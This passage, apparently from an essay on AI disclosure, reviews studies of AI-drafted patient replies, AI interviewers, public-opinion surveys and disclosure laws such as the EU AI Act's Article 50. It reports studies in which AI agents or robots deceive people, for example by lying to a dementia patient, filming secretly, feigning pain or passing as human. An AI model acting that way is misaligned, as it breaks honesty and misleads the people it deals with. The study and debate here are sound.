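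The hospital can also discourage lies without deceiving anyone. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) had people report a private random draw for money, with a risk that a human or a machine would check the report and fine them for lying. Participants who knew how the checking worked cheated to a similar extent whether the checker was a human or a machine, and they cheated more with the machine only when the process was unclear. A waiting-list chatbot could therefore tell patients that a doctor will compare their answers with their notes, provided that this is true.

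### Replies drafted for a doctor

AI also drafts answers to questions patients send their doctors. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in late 2023. Participants read imaginary exchanges about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a possible cancer. The researchers varied whether a doctor or an AI wrote the reply, and separately whether a label named a human author, an AI author or none.

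Participants were 0.30 points more satisfied, on a five-point scale, with replies the AI had written, and they also felt more cared for. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed. But participants were 0.13 points less satisfied when a reply was labelled as the AI's rather than a human's, whoever had written it. The share who were satisfied was 78% under the AI label and 82% under the human one. The experiments on emotional support found the same pattern.

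The loss is too small to give a clinic much excuse for silence. The researchers found no sign that the two effects interact, and if they simply add up, a correctly labelled AI reply would still score about 0.17 points higher than a correctly labelled human one. Participants rated unlabelled replies much like replies labelled as human, which suggests that they assumed a doctor had written them. A clinic that doesn't disclose its use of AI therefore benefits from a false belief that it can expect patients to hold.

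The AI label made no more difference when the subject was a possible cancer than when it was a prescription. This is surprising if the trust account is right, but these participants were not waiting for a scan result, and they may have cared mainly about whether the answer was clear and correct.

When participants ranked five ways of disclosing the AI, the most popular was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." A third of them put it first. This wording reassures patients by naming someone responsible, but it is false if the AI wrote the message and Dr. T. only approved it. As with Koko's label, the clinic could say who did what: "An AI drafted this reply and Dr. T. checked it."

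### Who reads the answers and who decides

The popularity of that wording suggests that patients may care less about who wrote a message than about who takes responsibility for it. A patient who asks whether to stop taking a tablet needs a safe answer, and she has most of what she wanted from her doctor if the doctor has read her question, corrected the draft and accepted responsibility for it. The doctor's check matters in practice, because *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real clinics nearly always had to edit the AI's drafts before sending them.

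The same is true of many job interviews. A friendly woman might interview an applicant by reading questions from a screen, after which a program scores his answers and rejects him without anyone looking at them. Although he talked only to a person, he has more to complain about than someone whom Anna, an AI, interviewed and a human recruiter turned down. He believed the woman was forming an opinion of him, and he has nobody to ask for a reason. Telling him truthfully that a human would conduct the interview would have strengthened his mistaken belief.

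So an applicant needs to know who will decide, and a patient needs to know who will read her answers and when. The statement "I'm an AI" gives them neither piece of information and may mislead them. The woman who admits to the bottle of wine may think that only the machine will see her answer, when a surgeon will read it in the morning. She may still admit it if she is told about the surgeon. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey method in which people seal their written answers in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way than they would aloud, although they know that somebody will open the envelope later.

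People who can choose between an AI and a human may also need to know what their choice will reveal about them. Applicants who picked Anna had somewhat lower test scores on average than those who picked a person, and in Maréchal's experiments, people who had reported suspiciously many wins were more likely to choose the online form the next time. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model in which employers use such choices as evidence, and weaker applicants end up worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random. Applicants who don't know that the employer is using their choice this way can't consider that when choosing.

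Whether the interviewer is an AI still matters when people know who is responsible. A recruiter who reviews a recording can't ask the question that the AI missed. Jabarian and Henkel also found that recruiters gave less weight to the interview, and more to the written language test, when the AI had conducted the interview. An applicant who talks well but writes badly might therefore prefer a human interviewer, even though a human makes the decision in both cases. And a doctor who signs the file afterwards can't give the woman who drinks the benefit of knowing, while she answered, that there was no person in front of her to feel ashamed before.

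## What the public asks for and what the law requires

Most Americans want to know when a healthcare provider uses AI, though fewer do when the AI only handles administrative tasks. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked 1,737 US adults in June 2026 whether a provider "should tell you if artificial intelligence (AI) is being used" for each of six tasks. 81% said yes for making a diagnosis and for analysing scans, and 80% for explaining lab results. The share fell to 72% for taking notes during an appointment, 64% for ordering prescription refills and 56% for scheduling an appointment. A third said a provider did not need to tell them about using AI for scheduling.

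Most surveys ask about AI in general, so this comparison is unusually useful. The 25-point gap between diagnosis and scheduling is far too large to be chance. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) points out that the highest figures are for tasks that can directly affect medical decisions. This is roughly what we would expect from the materiality test. A patient deciding whether to have an operation may want to know how the clinic reached its diagnosis, but the time of an appointment is the same whether a person or an AI entered it in the calendar.

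However, the survey is mostly about the use of AI, not about whether people know they are dealing with one. An AI that reads an X-ray never speaks to the patient, and one that takes notes only listens while she talks to her doctor. An AI that schedules appointments might speak to her on the phone or might just fill gaps in a diary. The answers are therefore better evidence of people's wish to know who makes a medical decision than of their wish to know who is talking to them.

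In Pew's full sample of 3,488 people, 72% said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about its use of AI, and 46% did not know whether any provider had ever used AI in their care. And 63% wanted more say over whether providers used it, which a notice alone would not give them. But 35% of respondents who used chatbots had asked one for health information they were uncomfortable talking about, so the survey doesn't show a general wish to avoid AI.

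### A yes that costs nothing

General questions produce large majorities too. Johns Hopkins University designed a survey that the polling firm SurveyUSA ran online with 2,122 American adults in April and May 2026, Daily Caller News Foundation reports. Three-quarters wanted to be told when they were interacting with AI, according to Newswav's *Hate talking to AI customer support?*, and about 70% said help from a real human should be a legal right.

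The polling company Ipsos asks people in many countries whether they agree that "Products and services using artificial intelligence should have to disclose that use", as quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In 2025, 79% of respondents agreed, and 40% of all respondents agreed strongly, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026) reports 85% agreement in New Zealand.

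The Ipsos statement covers a phone camera that sharpens photographs as well as a chatbot that poses as a grieving widow. Someone may agree with it while thinking of a faked video, without considering a restaurant booking. So we cannot infer from the figure whether people care more about knowing they are dealing with an AI in one setting than in another.

Respondents can also say yes without having to sit through a notice on every call, wait longer for a human or pay more for the service. Most of the job applicants in the Philippines chose the AI when a human interview was harder to schedule. Their choice shows that a stated preference for humans may be poor evidence of what people will give up to deal with one. But the applicants knew they were choosing an AI, so we can't conclude that they would have been content not to know.

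A survey could measure this better by limiting how often respondents can require disclosure. It might describe ten kinds of conversation, let each respondent require a notice in only three, and ask how long they would wait for a human in each. The results would still show only how many people care, not whether they have a good reason to.

People's explanations are more helpful on that point. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) asked people whether disclosure was necessary in imagined cases where someone had written with AI help. People considered how formal the writing was and how much the AI had done. One person thought disclosure unnecessary because using AI that way "isn't really any different than having a friend to bounce ideas off". Others can examine that reason, which would fail if the AI had written the whole text.

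### How people judge deception by machines

Researchers can also find out what people care about by describing a deception and asking how wrong it is. In *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023) gave 424 online workers in the United States five stories about deception on the job. The deceiver was a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, or a spokesperson for a drug company or a government. Some participants read that the deceiver was a human and others that it was an AI. In one story, the marketing expert says nothing false but makes a deal look better than a competitor's by exploiting many people's mistaken belief that a quarter is more than a third.

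Participants rated, from 0 to 10, how morally permissible the behaviour was. Whether the deceiver was a human or an AI changed the rating by only 0.02 points after the researchers allowed for age, income and other differences. The participant's role in the story (victim, beneficiary or bystander) also made no significant difference.

This is some evidence against the idea that the public already holds AI to stricter standards than people, as Tarsney thinks we should. But his argument rests on what AI can do to millions of people at once, and Sarkadi and his co-authors acknowledge that their stories left out large-scale deception. Their sample was also not representative of the country. The stories concerned misleading claims about the world, so they don't show what people think of an AI that passes as human.

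If the deception came to light, the participants did hold the person or organisation that benefited less responsible, by about half a point, when an AI rather than a human had done the deceiving. One explanation is that they could also blame the AI's developers, who had no counterpart in the human stories. If the public will blame a company less for an AI's deception, the company has an incentive to use an AI to mislead people. A notice that names the person or organisation the AI acts for would make it harder to avoid some of the blame this way.

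In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested reactions to Danaher's three kinds of robot deception. Each of 498 participants read one of three stories. In the first, a care robot tells a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease that her husband, who died three years ago, will be home soon. In the second, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest. In the third, a robot working in a shop complains that carrying a sofa will leave it sore. Its colleague feels concerned, tells it to stop and asks another worker to help her instead.

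| Story | Kind of deception | Average approval, from −100 to +100 | Said it was deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's husband | External state | +22.7 | 55% |
| The secret filming | Hidden state | −74.6 | 73% |
| The sore robot | Superficial state | −39.3 | 55% |

People thus found the lie to Maria roughly as deceptive as the robot's complaint, but they approved of the lie and disapproved of the complaint. When asked to justify the lie, many said that it spared Maria pain or prevented harm. People agreed with Danaher that secret filming was the worst of the three. But he holds that a robot's show of feeling usually isn't deception, while more than half of those who read about the sore robot called its behaviour deceptive. He might answer that this robot would fail his test of consistent behaviour, since it would presumably show no stiffness the next day.

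The study used only one story for each kind of deception, so we can't tell whether people were responding to the kind of deception or to the motive behind it. Few people would have approved of Danaher's own example, a medical robot that lies to sell treatment. Everyone in the three stories knew that the robot was a robot, but the responses suggest that knowing this doesn't remove people's objection to a false appeal for sympathy. Anita gave the robot a rest it didn't need, much as the restaurant owner gave a discount to an anxious buyer who didn't exist.

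An older set of negotiation experiments supports the same conclusion. USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (2020) reports that people readily endorsed being nice or tough to get what they wanted, but were less willing to endorse lying, withholding information or using negative emotions to manipulate. By that ranking, the van's buyer could have let his AI haggle hard but not feign distress.

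### When the law requires disclosure

Legislators have to say which interactions a disclosure law covers, so each law implies a view of when it matters that people know they are dealing with an AI. The laws also reflect what a legislature could pass and a regulator could enforce, and a gap in a law may be an oversight or a compromise.

California's bot law, passed in 2018, is the narrowest. It forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. Whoever uses the bot can avoid liability by clearly disclosing that it is a bot. The law follows the deception account but limits it to these two purposes. It makes sense to begin with sales and votes, because people have a strong motive to use trickery to win them. But the law does not cover an ordinary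 phone call, and it gives no claim to someone who spends an evening unknowingly arguing with a bot about railways.

Maine's 2025 law requires a business to give notice if its use of a chatbot or similar technology might otherwise lead a reasonable consumer to believe that she is dealing with a human, whatever the business intended. Like Tarsney's definition, this test depends on the effect on the listener. A company that gave its chatbot a woman's name and photograph could not excuse itself by saying that it only wanted to seem friendly. If the chatbot were plainly mechanical, the company would not have to give notice.

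Utah introduced two disclosure rules in 2024 and narrowed them in 2025. In an ordinary consumer transaction, a business must disclose its AI only if the customer clearly asks whether she is dealing with a human. In licensed occupations, such as medicine, the business must tell her without being asked when it uses AI for a high-risk exchange, for example one in which the AI collects health or financial details and gives advice on an important personal decision.

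The first of Utah's rules protects only people who clearly ask whether they are dealing with an AI. For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers gave 784 people in 49 countries imagined conversations and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions. Another 18% were questions about the other party's life, such as "Are you married?", and 37% contained no explicit test, though some of these people had misunderstood the task. Direct questions were less common in dating scenarios, probably because people feared offending a real match. A law that requires disclosure only in response to a clear question may therefore give the least protection to people for whom asking is riskiest.

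The European Union takes the opposite approach. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people are informed they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" in the circumstances. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Houthoff's *AI Act* (2026) confirms. According to CMS, another law firm, breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million, or more for large companies.

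This duty applies whatever the conversation is for and whatever is at stake in it. According to News Decoder, the preamble to the article warns that AI can impersonate and deceive people, while the European Commission's guidance says a notice will help them make informed decisions and judge how far to trust a chatbot. Those reasons draw on all three accounts, but they apply much more strongly to a loan or a friendship than to a question about opening hours. The best defence of so broad a rule is that a regulator can easily check whether a system gives notice, but can hardly examine each call to see whether anything important depended on it.

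Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a recent amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 but left the duty to give notice in place. High-risk systems include many that employers use to select staff. For more than a year, then, a European job applicant has a right to learn that her interviewer is an AI, but the main safeguards on how such systems assess her, which she may need more, do not yet apply.

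The exception for obvious cases will become harder to apply as AI callers spread. If AIs made half of all sales calls, everyone might know that callers are often machines, but it still wouldn't be obvious that a particular caller was one.

Twelve American states have laws on companion chatbots, and all of them require a clear notice that the user is communicating with an AI. Tobey and colleagues found that most of these laws cover only chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over several conversations, while five states use broader language. Every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots used for business purposes or other narrow functions. These laws come closest to the trust account because they apply to products that people may turn to for affection.

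All twelve laws also require companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and direct users to help. Some forbid a chatbot to present itself as a mental health professional, and Colorado extends this to other licensed occupations, including lawyers and dietitians. California has since added duties for companion chatbots available to children, including risk assessments and settings that only a parent can change, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*. Legislators evidently doubt that telling users they are talking to an AI is enough to keep them safe.

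| Law | In force | When the duty to disclose arises | Closest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | July 2019 | Someone uses a bot online to mislead people into a purchase or sale, or to sway a vote | Deception, judged by intention |
| Utah's AI disclosure rules | May 2024, narrowed May 2025 | A consumer clearly asks, or a licensed service uses AI in a high-risk exchange | Consent and trust |
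| Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | A reasonable consumer might otherwise think she is dealing with a human | Deception, judged by effect |
| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | August 2026 | A person deals directly with an AI, unless this is obvious | All three |
| Companion laws of twelve US states | New York, California and Hawaii now; nine others in 2027 | A person uses a chatbot that the law counts as a companion | Trust |

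The restaurant owner would get little help from the American laws. California's would not apply because the booking came by phone, and Utah's and Maine's would not apply because she was not the consumer. These consumer rules are written for businesses that use AI to talk to customers, and they don't cover a worker who answers a call from a customer's AI. California's law might cover the van sale if the buyer hid the AI to deceive her into selling. Maine's would not, because it protects people who buy from a business, and she was selling to a private person.

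None of the American laws in the table covers the reply about her father's death, because nobody sold her anything, sought her vote or offered her a companion. Only the European rule would probably cover it. Twelve states require notices for users of companion apps, although these users have usually chosen an app because it offers an AI. The notices still serve a purpose, since some users lose sight of that fact. But the laws require disclosure mostly in companion apps, where few people start out with a false belief about what they are talking to, and hardly at all in cases like condolences from a stranger.

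### What a majority's wish can prove

A majority's wish to know something does not by itself create a duty to tell them. If three-quarters of customers wanted to know where a caller had grown up, a caller who had lost his foreign accent would still not have to tell them. A duty can also exist when only a minority cares. Suppose nine in ten people who write to a support service don't mind whether a volunteer is human. The tenth may still have a claim to know, because she is looking for a person's sympathy, even if the others are not.

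A widespread wish can still be a good reason to pass a law. A legislature can require something as simple as an announcement because many people find it useful. Likewise, it requires shops to display prices, and it doesn't have to show that each shopper would otherwise be wronged. Article 50 might therefore be a sensible law even if most booking calls made by undisclosed AIs had wronged nobody.

Once such a law is in force, it can change what people are owed. If Europeans come to expect an announcement, a company that stays silent will mislead them, even on calls where silence would once have been harmless. The public's wish will then have helped create a duty, but only through a rule that people have come to rely on. That reliance also helps dishonest callers, because people who are used to being told about an AI will more readily assume that a caller who says nothing is human.

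Public opinion might also help show what a reasonable person would take into account, which is the standard in the materiality test. But it is weak evidence if people are mistaken about the facts. Carol's belief about the council would have been just as wrong if a thousand residents had shared it. Some of Pew's respondents may have made a similar mistake by picturing an AI diagnosing patients with no doctor involved.

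Pollsters could separate these cases by telling respondents that a doctor checks every diagnosis and accepts responsibility for it, then asking again whether they want to know about the AI. Those who no longer wanted to know had mainly wanted a doctor's judgement, and the clinic could meet their concern by telling them about the check. Those who still wanted to know could say why. They might expect a tired doctor to approve whatever the AI suggested, a risk that anyone deciding about an operation might consider.

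The third of respondents who don't need to hear about AI in scheduling and the majority who do want to may both be reasonable. The British ruling behind the materiality test allowed for such differences by also covering information that a particular patient was known to care about. A clinic could follow the ruling by asking each patient once which uses of AI she wants to hear about, although it would still have to decide what to tell patients who don't answer.

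The third possibility is that surveys only record habits formed while AI is new. In Pew's survey, 49% of respondents said they did not use chatbots, and their views may change if they start. Moral attitudes can also change with experience. The negotiation researchers at the University of Southern California suggested that people may become more deceptive as they gain bargaining experience. If so, that would show only that they had got used to deception, which would not make it acceptable.

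We can ask whether a person's wish to know about an AI would survive if the AI did its job perfectly. A patient who wants to know about automated scheduling because she fears a mix-up would have little reason to care after years of correct appointments. But a woman who wants to know whether anybody read her letter about her father would still have reason to care, because however good the AI's reply was, she would be just as wrong to think that her letter had moved someone.

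On the deception account, by contrast, what people now assume matters because it affects whether silence misleads them. Surveys that ask people who they think is answering are therefore more useful here than surveys that ask whether they want to be told. *RealityTest* included one such survey, of 503 people in Britain. Of these, 62.6% had at some time been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, and about nine in ten of the experiences they described involved customer service.

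If so many people are already unsure, a company that doesn't disclose that its chat agent is an AI may no longer be misleading them into believing it's a person. But a customer who thinks she is equally likely to be talking to a person or an AI still doesn't know whether to explain her recent operation, or whether ending the conversation will offend anyone.
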